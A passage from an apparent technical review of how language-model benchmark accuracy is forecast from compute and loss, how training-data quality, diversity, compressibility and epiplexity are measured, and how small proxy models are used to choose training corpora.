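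Both sides are probably right about different cases. Exact matching can easily produce a jump in accuracy on long answers, but it can't explain clusters that remain under a continuous measure. Forecasting requires a measure that improves before accuracy does. In the ten-token example, the probability of each token rises first. On Du and colleagues' four hard tasks, the training loss fell steadily, but nobody could have told from it in advance that the threshold would be at 2.2.

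### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Two-stage methods can add the error of one stage to that of the next. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, avoided this by leaving loss out. They first rescaled the accuracy Q so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

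They then fitted a power law to its logarithm, keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed:

−ln Q′ = A/C^α

This formula produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q′ on a task with four options. Accuracy could then go from 30% to 44%, 63%, 78% and 88%, with the largest gain in the middle. The formula has no irreducible term because a perfect score is possible in principle, although wrongly marked questions lower the ceiling in practice. A second version replaces compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens, as in Hoffmann's law. Its average relative error on held-out models was 6.4%.

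Krajewski and colleagues tested their direct law in 130 experiments on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the results of larger ones. In their comparison of methods, the direct law had an average relative error of 2.0%, against 6.4% and 6.7% for two kinds of two-stage forecast. In a separate breakdown of twelve benchmarks, however, its error averaged 4.7% and ranged from 0.6% on easy science questions to 13.4% on a coding test, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

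Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy in one step from model and data size, their average error exceeded 30 points. But the two experiments were very different. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs less than 5 points above chance when fitting the law, and predicted accuracy for models with at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Bhagia and colleagues' large models used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model on their ladder. Krajewski and colleagues' results make a good case for direct forecasts when the predicted model uses only a few times more compute than the fitted runs, but they don't show which method is better when it uses far more.

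The direct law's forecasts also became reliable only above a certain level of compute, which differed between tasks. They depended on the training data too, since models trained only on C4 stayed close to chance on code and mathematics. For coding tasks, Krajewski and colleagues extended the law to predict the chance of solving a problem within k attempts, with an average relative error of 7.9% on held-out results.

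### Using the loss on each token

Two models can have the same average loss but differ in which tokens they predict well. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference by training a small neural network to predict a range for a language model's future accuracy on a task. The network's inputs are the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 tokens of web text, the model's past accuracy on the task, and the amount of compute between measurements. The method does not assume that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve or any other formula.

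Hu and colleagues trained the network on 144 published training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. They then gave it the first 20% of a new run and had it predict the accuracies in the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve based on average loss, even though they gave the curve the true future loss rather than a forecast. The curve's error was about four times higher on unfamiliar model families than on new runs of familiar ones, and the network did much better than the curve on both.

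Most of the improvement seems to come from the past accuracies and not from the losses on individual tokens. Hu and colleagues also trained one version of the network without any loss information and another with only the average probability. Averaging their published results over ten benchmarks, with MMLU counted as one, gives these errors:

| Method | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| S-shaped curve from average loss | 3.6 |
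| Network with past accuracy and average probability | 2.8 |
| Network with past accuracy only | 2.1 |
| Network with past accuracy and individual token probabilities | 1.8 |

Adding the average probability made the network worse overall, while adding the individual probabilities improved it slightly. This supports Hu and colleagues' claim that averaging loses useful information, but that information added only about 0.3 points here. The network also solves an easier problem than a ladder of small models, because it is given measurements from the start of the run it predicts. A developer deciding whether to begin an expensive run does not have those measurements.

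### How many tasks scale predictably?

A prediction method can look reliable because its developers tested it on tasks where performance is easy to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined all 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had available, not only the 17 in their main average. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of the 46 (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to extrapolate.

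Lourie, Hu and Cho also showed that the choice of validation text, on which researchers measure the loss, can reverse a comparison of training data. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed better than models trained on C4 at the same loss on C4 text. At the same loss on program code, the C4 models seemed better, although the answers to the CoQA questions had not changed. RedPajama contains far more code than C4, so its models probably had a lower loss on code without being any better at conversation. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve of accuracy against loss when the validation text was C4, but different curves when it was code.

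Finally, they compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of another group that had used some of the same training data and tasks. As loss decreased, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' set-up but improved steadily in the other group's. The two groups used different model designs and question formats, and Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's results showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, so the results are not evidence that the task is unpredictable.

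The 39% figure also depends on the models tested. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters, and many had far fewer, so some tasks may have looked flat or noisy because nearly all the models were guessing. The share could be higher for stronger models or lower on harder tasks, so 39% isn't a general success rate.

Averaging across tasks recovers some of the regularity, as Gadre and colleagues showed with 17 tasks, but an average is of little use for predicting one particular ability. For single tasks, other measures can predict accuracy better than average loss does. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses measures such as how often the right token is among a model's top three guesses. In forecasts made during the training of one 7-billion-parameter model, this approach was typically off by 2 points on later ARC-Challenge accuracy, compared with 7 for an S-shaped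 curve based on loss. On ARC-Easy, however, it was off by 5 points, while one of the loss-based curves was off by 0.1, so the best measure differed even between two sets of questions from the same source.

Better tuning may help too. Krajewski and colleagues used one carefully tuned recipe for all their models and found smooth trends on twelve benchmarks, including some that others had found difficult. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better techniques may overcome the problems they found, and compare these problems to the unreliable training of early neural networks. Until then, they advise researchers to plot the results for each task in their own set-up and check that a trend exists before extrapolating it.

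## Measuring the quality and richness of training data

Models trained on different text can reach the same loss and still have different abilities, so predicting those abilities also requires some measure of the training data. Data richness has no agreed definition. Researchers have tried to measure it by rating document quality, comparing how much documents differ from one another, compressing them, and estimating how much structure a model can learn from them.

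### Quality scores

Developers often filter web pages with a quality classifier, a model that gives each page a score. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes one that selects educational text. Its creators had a large model, Llama 3 70B, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, then trained a classifier on those ratings. Running the classifier over 15 trillion tokens of web text took 6,000 hours of chip time and produced the FineWeb-Edu collection. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, or 9% of the text, and lowering the threshold to 2 left 5.4 trillion.

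Models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored much higher on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA than models trained on other open web collections. On MMLU, they matched the final score from Matrix, another collection, with almost ten times fewer tokens. However, these benchmarks consist largely of school and university questions, so the filter favours text that resembles them. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' comparison, models trained on FineWeb-Edu had lower losses than models trained on C4 on ARC-Easy, but slightly higher losses on HellaSwag, which tests everyday sentence completion.

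Classifiers also differ in which pages they rate highly. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier with one based on *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a project to find better training sets. The first is designed to find educational pages, and the second informative ones. On one snapshot of Common Crawl, they shared only 368 of their top 1,000 websites. A high score shows that a page fits one definition of quality, which may not suit the developer's task.

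### Diversity

A quality classifier rates each document separately, so a thousand near-copies of one excellent page could all pass. Diversity measures compare pieces of text with each other. *Beyond Scale* (2023) proposes a diversity coefficient, the average distance between random batches of text:

diversity = average of d(f(B₁), f(B₂)) over pairs of batches B₁ and B₂

Here f is Task2Vec, a method that runs a batch through a fixed network and records how strongly each parameter affects the predictions. Batches that depend on the same parameters get similar lists of numbers, so the distance d between them is small.

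The coefficient agreed with human intuitions about variety, and public pretraining datasets scored high relative to reference values for very low and very high diversity. This is good evidence that the coefficient measures variety, but varied text isn't necessarily useful.

The coefficient also depends on how one forms the batches. Suppose a collection is half recipes and half contracts. If each batch covers only one subject, many pairs of batches will be far apart. If every batch contains equal amounts of both, the batches will look alike and the coefficient will be lower, even though the collection is the same.

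### Compressibility

File-compression programs such as gzip replace repeated strings with short references, so the compressed size of a text is a quick estimate of its unpredictability. A language model's loss estimates the same quantity, as *Entropy Law* (2024) points out. gzip's estimate is much cruder but requires no training.

Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, tested whether the compressibility of training data affects the scaling law. Pandey generated datasets from artificial grammars of increasing complexity, trained models with 4.2 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 100 million tokens of each, and fitted a law of Hoffmann's form to the losses. The table gives the fitted exponents for five datasets. A higher compression ratio (compressed size divided by original size) means the text is harder to compress. The last two columns, calculated from the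 exponents, show how fast the best model size and amount of data grow with compute.

| Compression ratio | α (parameters) | β (tokens) | Best model size grows as | Best amount of data grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.05 | 1.31 | C^0.55 | C^0.45 |
| 0.23 | 0.88 | 1.06 | C^0.55 | C^0.45 |
| 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.60 | C^0.39 | C^0.61 |
| 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.60 | C^0.40 | C^0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.14 | C^0.20 | C^0.80 |

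When text is harder to compress, more of the extra compute should go to data. With ten times the compute, the best model for the simplest grammar is 3.6 times larger and trains on 2.8 times as many tokens. For the most complex grammar, it is 1.6 times larger and trains on 6.3 times as many tokens. The exponents still changed with compressibility when Pandey fixed the vocabulary size, and they were about the same for three grammars with similar compression ratios.

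The fitted irreducible loss is negative for four of the five datasets, and is −1,693 for one of them. This is a serious flaw because entropy can't be negative. Errors in the irreducible loss can distort the exponents, so the direction of the trend is more credible than its size.

Program code compresses further than ordinary prose, which implies that the best code models are larger and train on less text than Hoffmann's rule suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slightly higher exponent for model size on code, which weakly supports this. Pandey also estimates that allowing for compressibility could cut the compute needed to match the code model StarCoder by 24%, but this is a rough calculation that has not been tested experimentally.

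### Structure and noise

How well a text compresses doesn't show whether it is good training data. A file that repeats one sentence compresses to almost nothing, and a model soon predicts it perfectly but learns only that sentence. A file of random characters hardly compresses, and training doesn't help a model predict it. Useful text compresses to a degree between these extremes, but a worthless mixture of the repeated sentence and random characters can compress by the same amount.

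Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure that separates structure from noise. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure that an observer with limited compute can extract from data. To define it, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one with the lowest total:

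total = length of P in bits + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The first part is the space needed to write down the patterns. The second is the space needed to record everything that the patterns don't predict. For the best program, the first part is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy. An invented example with a million bits of data shows how this works:

| Program | Within the time limit? | Length | Unpredicted part | Total |
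|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as random | Yes | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Uses basic patterns | Yes | 2,000 | 800,000 | 802,000 |
| Uses detailed patterns | Yes | 50,000 | 600,000 | 650,000 |
| Uses very detailed patterns | Yes | 200,000 | 590,000 | 790,000 |
| Simulates the source of the data | No | 10,000 | 300,000 | 310,000 |

The third program is the best of those that run in time, so the epiplexity is its length, 50,000 bits. The fourth predicts slightly better, but it is 150,000 bits longer and saves only 10,000 bits of data. If the data were random, no program could predict them better than chance, so the shortest program would be best and the epiplexity would be close to zero. It would also be close to zero for a simple repeating pattern, because a very short program predicts that perfectly.

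The time limit matters because some data look random only to an observer who can't do enough computation. For example, a pseudorandom number generator turns a short secret key into a long string of digits. With unlimited compute, an observer could find the key and predict the whole string. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with realistic limits on compute, such a string has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

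More compute usually reveals more structure, but it can also make a simpler explanation feasible. In the example, a longer time limit would allow the simulation and reduce the epiplexity to 10,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues observed a similar drop when they trained models to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly changes according to a fixed rule. With little compute, the models had to learn a growing collection of recurring shapes and how they collide. Above a certain compute budget, calculating each step in turn worked better, and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues expect such cases to be rare in natural data.

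### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use trained neural networks instead. Their simpler estimate adds up how much the model improved on each token:

epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss on token i when first seen − final model's loss on token i)

The richness of training data can be measured as the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. An invented example, with a billion tokens of each kind of text, shows why perplexity is a poor measure of richness. The example uses the average loss in the last quarter of training as the final model's loss.

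| Text | Average loss in each quarter of training | Final perplexity | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated sentence | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 25 million nats |
| Random characters | 4.6, 4.6, 4.6, 4.6 | 100 | 0 |
| Ordinary prose | 5.0, 3.5, 3.1, 3.0 | 20 | 650 million nats |

Finzi and colleagues found the same three patterns in an experiment with cellular automata. They trained models to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps under three rules. With rule 15, the loss quickly reached its minimum. With rule 30, it hardly fell at all. With rule 54, it kept falling slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was much higher. The three rules are equally short, so the length of the program that produces the data does not determine how much a model can learn from that data.

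For a large dataset, one can calculate the area from a scaling law. If model size is not a limit, Hoffmann's formula gives

epiplexity ≈ β/(1 − β) × D × B/D^β

With the published coefficients, a trillion tokens contain about 70 billion nats (13 gigabytes) of structure. This is less than 4% of the information in the text, and the rest is detail that the model can't predict.

The area is only a rough estimate, because it is the difference between two upper bounds and may not itself be a bound. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives it more theoretical support by proving that a closely related quantity is at least as large as a description length for the model's parameters, apart from a correction term.

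Finzi and colleagues also developed a stricter method, in which a student model learns from text generated by a teacher model. The estimate is the sum of the KL divergences between teacher and student during training. This method typically takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler one. The simpler method's estimates are usually several times higher, but both methods rank similar datasets in much the same order.

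### Does epiplexity predict generalisation?

In the clearest experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position first. The second format is harder to predict because the model has to infer moves that could have led to that position, and it gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After further training, both groups of models were equally good at chess puzzles, but those trained on the second format were much better at judging which side was ahead. Choosing the format with the lower perplexity would therefore have given worse results on that task.

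Comparisons of natural data are less conclusive. Text had the highest estimated epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, whose information was over 99% random. This ranking fits the observation that training on text transfers to more tasks than training on images, but many other differences between text and images could explain the broader transfer. Finzi and colleagues also re-examined Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), an existing method that chooses more text from sources where the loss is falling quickly. ADO gave higher epiplexity, better benchmark scores and lower perplexity on two unfamiliar collections than ordinary sampling. However, this compares only two training runs, and ADO selects for something very close to what epiplexity measures.

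*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes the link between epiplexity and generalisation as "largely untested". The researchers, who include two of the original authors, trained a 124-million-parameter model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile. The correlation between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven tasks was 0.88, but with only five points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.99. Similarity between the training data and the tasks may also explain part of the correlation, as training on the Pile's web pages alone gave better scores than ADO did.

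Su and colleagues then used predicted gains in epiplexity to select training data. Models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this data averaged 43.3% accuracy on ten tasks, compared with 42.8% for ADO and 42.2% for ordinary sampling. For the smaller models, the advantage over ADO was 0.1 points, which is within the variation between runs.

These early results are encouraging, but nobody has shown that epiplexity can predict how well a large model will do on a given task. Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures how much structure the data contains, not how relevant that structure is to a particular task. A model could learn a great deal from chess games without getting any better at medical questions.

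### Repeated data and quality in scaling laws

Strict filtering leaves less text, so developers may have to train on it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that models trained on the same total number of tokens had a consistently higher loss if fewer of those tokens were unique. Their scaling law replaces the number of training tokens D with a smaller effective number:

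D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains that this formula approximates a series in which each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. The constant R* determines how quickly the value falls. After R* repeats, the repeated tokens are worth about 37% less in total than the same number of new tokens.

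This example uses 100 billion unique tokens, Hoffmann's published coefficients and an R* of 15, chosen for illustration:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Data term in the loss | Data term if all tokens were new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion | 0.236 | 0.232 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion | 0.177 | 0.157 |
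| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion | 0.160 | 0.122 |

Four passes over the same text are almost as good as four times as much new text. Later passes add less and less, and the effective number of tokens cannot exceed 1.6 trillion, however long training continues. In practice, too many repeats can make a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues report that their law greatly underestimates the final loss of runs that start to deteriorate partway through, such as some with 44 passes.

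A quality term can similarly count better text as extra text. If each token of a filtered collection counts as q ordinary tokens, one can replace D′ with q × D′. Newer laws combine the two effects. For example, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) cites InfoLaw, which covers both repetition and mixtures weighted by quality.

The FineWeb thresholds show why quality and repetition need to be considered together. Suppose a developer wants to train on 15 trillion tokens, again with an R* of 15:

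| Text used | Unique tokens | Passes | Effective tokens before counting quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of FineWeb | 15 trillion | 1 | 15.0 trillion |
| Score of at least 2 | 5.4 trillion | 2.8 | 14.5 trillion |
| Score of at least 3 | 1.3 trillion | 11.5 | 11.1 trillion |

The strictest filter is worthwhile only if the text it keeps is at least 1.35 times as valuable per token as unfiltered text. A shorter run of 1.3 trillion tokens would not need to repeat any text, so any improvement in quality would justify the filter. The best threshold therefore depends on how many tokens the developer plans to train on.

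A single quality factor is still a simplification, because its value depends on the target text and training data can also change the lowest loss a model could ever reach on that text. If the data affect the exponents too, as Pandey's results suggest, the benefit of better text will grow or shrink with scale.

### How much do data features improve forecasts?

Few developers release their full training data, so outsiders can't calculate most of these measures for published models. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead uses simpler information, such as the percentages of code, books and web pages in the training data. The team collected this information, along with details of each network's design, for 92 base models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters.

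When a model's training data was not fully documented, researchers inferred its contents from text the model generated. They had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt, then sorted the texts by type. Among models with known training data, the share of web-like text in the output correlated at 0.92 with the actual share of web text in the training data.

Liu and colleagues then trained decision trees to predict benchmark scores and tested them on models held out from training. The table shows each method's average error in percentage points. The first method always predicts the median score of the other models, the second uses only the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the third can use every feature.

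| Benchmark | Median score | Size and tokens | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 13.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| MMLU (with five examples) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The extra features reduced the error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28% compared with size and tokens alone. Across the nine tests scored by accuracy, the average error was 12.0 points when predicting the median score for every model, 5.2 when using size and tokens, and 4.3 when using all features. Most of the improvement over the median therefore came from scale. The gain from the extra features may be slightly overstated, because Liu and colleagues chose the features that worked best on the same 92 models they used to measure the error.

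The share of code in the training data was among the most useful features for predicting performance. Models with more than about 20–25% code tended to do better on HumanEval but worse on language tasks, and 15–25% seemed to be a reasonable compromise. Models that generated a higher share of web-like text tended to score lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Details of network design unrelated to size mattered much less.

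These are correlations among models that differ in many ways at once, and developers may be less likely to release a model that turned out badly. Liu and colleagues trained some small models of their own, which largely confirmed the findings about code and web text. Liu and colleagues' decision trees can't extrapolate beyond the model sizes and numbers of training tokens in the database, so they are suitable for comparing models within that range but not for forecasting a much larger one.

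## Choosing training data with small test models

Measures computed from the text alone give only a rough idea of which corpus will produce the best model, so most developers test candidate corpora by training on them. Because a full-size run on each would cost far too much, they train a small model, often called a proxy model, on each corpus, keeping the network design and number of tokens the same across corpora. They then use the corpus that produced the best-scoring small model for the large run. This assumes that the best corpus for a small model is also the best for a large one.

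Developers usually rank corpora by the benchmark results of models trained on them, although these results are noisy for small models. Pretraining loss is unsuitable because each model's loss is measured on its own corpus, which favours text that is easy to predict. A corpus that repeated one sentence would score best. Measuring every model's loss on the same text favours corpora that resemble that text. For example, when Lourie, Hu and Cho switched the validation text from web pages to program code, their ranking of RedPajama and C4 reversed.

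### How often small models pick the right corpus

Checking a choice of corpus requires training large models on the rejected corpora too. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this with 25 corpora, including well-known collections such as C4 and Dolma and variants that left out code, applied stricter quality filters or mixed two collections. They trained models of 14 sizes on each corpus, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter and three random starting points. They ranked the corpora by the average accuracy of the billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, and treated this ranking as correct.

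The main measure is decision accuracy, the share of pairs of corpora in which the small models pick the one that turns out better at the target size. Twenty-five corpora make 300 pairs, so guessing would get about 150 right. Models with 150 million parameters got about 240 right, or 80%, and each used only about 2% of the compute of a target model. Some of the roughly 60 mistakes probably did little harm, because decision accuracy counts a wrong choice between nearly equal corpora as a full error. Many corpora must have been nearly tied, since scores from repeated runs of the same billion-parameter model could have a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks.

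Decision accuracy rose steadily with the compute used to train the small models, and unfinished runs were as informative as finished runs that used the same compute. The compute needed varied widely between benchmarks. ARC-Easy gave useful rankings with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but HellaSwag needed much larger test models. On BoolQ, the choices were little better than guessing until the test models were partly trained copies of the target.

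As well as accuracy, Magnusson and colleagues tried continuous scores, including the average probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the answers offered, right or wrong. For small models, these two did at least as well as any other score, and usually better than accuracy. With them, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding tests at 0.01% of the target's compute, roughly what a model with 10 million parameters would use. Including the probability of wrong answers can help because a model that assigns high probability to all the options has probably been trained on text about the subject. Closer to the target size, accuracy and other scores that penalise wrong answers worked better.

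The team also fitted scaling laws to several small models for each corpus and chose the corpus with the highest extrapolated accuracy. None of the eight versions they tried chose better than ranking the corpora at one model size with the same compute. A likely reason is that errors affecting all corpora equally cancel out when the corpora are compared at a single size, while each extrapolated curve has errors of its own. Forecasts that are off by about four points, the average in Bhagia and colleagues' tests, can't reliably separate two corpora that will end up one point apart.

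A developer who has already started two runs can also use their early results to predict which will do better. Given the first 20% of each run, Hu and colleagues' network identified the better one 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for S-shaped curves based on loss.

The 80% figure comes from one ratio of tokens to parameters and from target models that are tiny by current standards. Repeating the test at frontier scale would take 25 frontier training runs.

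### Which benchmarks can separate two corpora

A benchmark is useful for choosing data only if the differences between corpora are larger than the random variation in its scores. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this into a ratio:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score, over models trained on different corpora with similar compute

noise = standard deviation ÷ average score, over the last few checkpoints of one training run

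signal-to-noise ratio = signal ÷ noise

Suppose models trained on different corpora score between 30% and 42% on one benchmark, and a single model's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.6 points near the end of training. If the spread between models and the standard deviation are each divided by the same average score, the averages cancel and the ratio of spread to standard deviation is 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. On another benchmark, the models score between 40% and 42% and the standard deviation is 0.5 points, so the ratio is 4. A ranking of the corpora on the second benchmark is much more likely to be due to chance.

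Estimating noise from checkpoints takes little extra compute because the developer already has them. Heineman and colleagues tested these estimates by training 20 extra models, ten with different random starting points and ten with the data in different orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between these models.

Across benchmarks, the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy in the DataDecide models, while signal and noise each correlated little with decision accuracy on their own. One weakness of the ratio is that its signal depends only on the best and worst models. If 24 corpora were nearly tied and one was much worse, the benchmark would have a high ratio but would be useless for choosing among the 24. Still, this measure of spread gave a higher correlation than the about 20 others the team compared.

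Replacing the usual score with bits per byte on the correct answer raised the ratio on most benchmarks. The table shows how this change affected choices made with 150-million-parameter models, but the ratios come from billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
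| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| Average of 30 tasks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

These gains are partly due to an easier target. Heineman and colleagues' formula applies the same score to the small and large models, so the last column shows how well bits per byte at the small size predicts bits per byte at the large size. But a developer wants to know which corpus will produce more correct answers. Magnusson and colleagues tested this and found that ranking the small models by the probability they gave the correct answer raised decision accuracy to about 80% on coding, but hardly helped on two mathematics benchmarks. When they ranked the large models by probability too, decision accuracy on mathematics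 also rose above 80%. The improvement on GSM8K in the table is therefore not evidence that small models can identify the best corpus for solving mathematics problems.

Two other changes helped a little. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average by 2.4 points. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, even though it made the test much shorter. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may also be a sign of badly written questions, because 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with many labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But about 7 would be expected by chance, so this is weak evidence.

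### Using the perplexities of public models

A developer can also learn from models that others have already trained. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, looked for websites on which a model's loss goes together with its benchmark results. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the bits per byte of 90 public models on pages from each of 9,841 web domains.
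2. For each domain, calculate how closely the models' ranking by loss matches their ranking by benchmark error.
3. Take all the text from the domain with the best match, then the next best, until there are enough tokens.
4. Train a simple classifier to recognise the selected text, and use it to choose individual pages from a larger collection.

For every pair of models, the second step takes the loss rank of the model with the higher benchmark error, subtracts the loss rank of the other, and adds up the results. Suppose three models are ranked from best to worst on a benchmark. If their loss ranks on one website are 1, 2 and 3, the differences are 1, 2 and 1, which sum to 4. If their ranks on another are 3, 1 and 2, the sum is −2. The method would take text from the first website and probably leave out the second. Using ranks keeps a few models with extreme losses from distorting the result.

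A correlation between low loss on a website's text and high benchmark scores doesn't prove that training on that website will help, because good models may simply be better at everything. Thrush and colleagues prove that choosing data by these correlations works if benchmark error rises with a weighted sum of the losses on different domains and none of the weights is negative. Real models may not meet this condition, so the method has to be tested by training models on the chosen data.

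The researchers first trained models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens and compared data selection methods on eight benchmarks. Their method had an average rank of 1.75 (1 is best), compared with 3.75 for unselected text. The DataComp-LM classifier also averaged 3.75 with its usual English filter, but four of the benchmarks were in other languages. When the researchers matched the language filter to each benchmark by hand, the classifier averaged 1.38, slightly ahead of their method.

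In later experiments, announced in advance, they trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on an average of 22 benchmarks. Their method beat the DataComp-LM classifier on lightly processed web text, and its advantage grew with model size. It gave no benefit on text that others had already filtered heavily. This could have been predicted from the correlations, which ranged only from 0.23 to 0.33 across the filtered domains, compared with −0.07 to 0.32 in the unfiltered text. The filtered websites all looked about equally good, so the method had little basis for choosing between them.

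### Scoring models on worked solutions

A small model that can't solve a problem may still find a correct solution more or less plausible. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, published in May 2026, uses this to compare models before their benchmark scores have risen above chance. A person or a strong model writes out solutions to the benchmark's questions, and the model under test predicts each token of them. It does not have to generate an answer. The method records ten statistics at each token, such as the loss, whether the true token was among the model's top five guesses, and how evenly the model spread its probability. It then averages each statistic over the solution in eight ways, some of which give more weight to rare tokens or to tokens where the model was uncertain. This gives 80 proxy metrics:

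metric = Σ (weight of token × statistic at token) ÷ Σ (weight of token)

For example, suppose a model's top five guesses include the true token for two common words but not for two rare ones. The plain average is 0.5. If each common word has three times the weight of a rare one, the metric is 6/8, or 0.75.

In one test, the researchers ranked 18 reasoning models on difficult mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. They fitted a weighted combination of the metrics to four benchmarks and tested it on two others. The predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The best single metric reached 0.54, so most of the improvement over loss came from combining several. The forecasts for a 7-billion-parameter model, based on only the first eighteenth of its training, had an average error of 2.4 points over all ten benchmarks,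 compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

The researchers tested data selection on DataDecide's 25 corpora. Their best metric, top-five accuracy with more weight on common tokens, reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about 0.001% of the target model's compute, which is enough to train a model with around 4 million parameters. Ordinary benchmark accuracy needed more than 10% of the target's compute to match this, roughly 10,000 times as much. The new metric also did better at almost every compute budget than rBridge, an earlier method that weights the loss on each token of a solution by the probability the strong model gave it.

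The 10,000-fold saving is relative to the weakest alternative. The simple probability scores in *DataDecide* already exceeded 80% on several individual benchmarks with 0.01% of the compute, so the saving over them is probably closer to tenfold. The researchers also seem to have picked the best of 80 metrics by checking each against the correct ranking of the same 25 corpora, which makes the result look better than it would on new ones. They acknowledge that no single metric was best in every setting. A fairer test would choose the metric first and then use it to rank new corpora.

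### When rankings change with scale

The corpus that gives the lowest loss in a small model is the wrong choice if another corpus overtakes it at larger sizes. Suppose the loss on a task is 0.60 + 0.40 × C^−0.1 for models trained on corpus A and 0.50 + 0.55 × C^−0.1 for corpus B, where C is the compute relative to the small test run. A is ahead in the test, with a loss of 1.00 compared with 1.05. But B's loss has a lower floor, 0.50 compared with 0.60, and B overtakes A at about 58 times the compute. Fitting a scaling law could in principle predict the crossing, but small models give poor estimates of the floor. Magnusson and colleagues saw trends cross frequently and found it hard to distinguish real crossings from noise.

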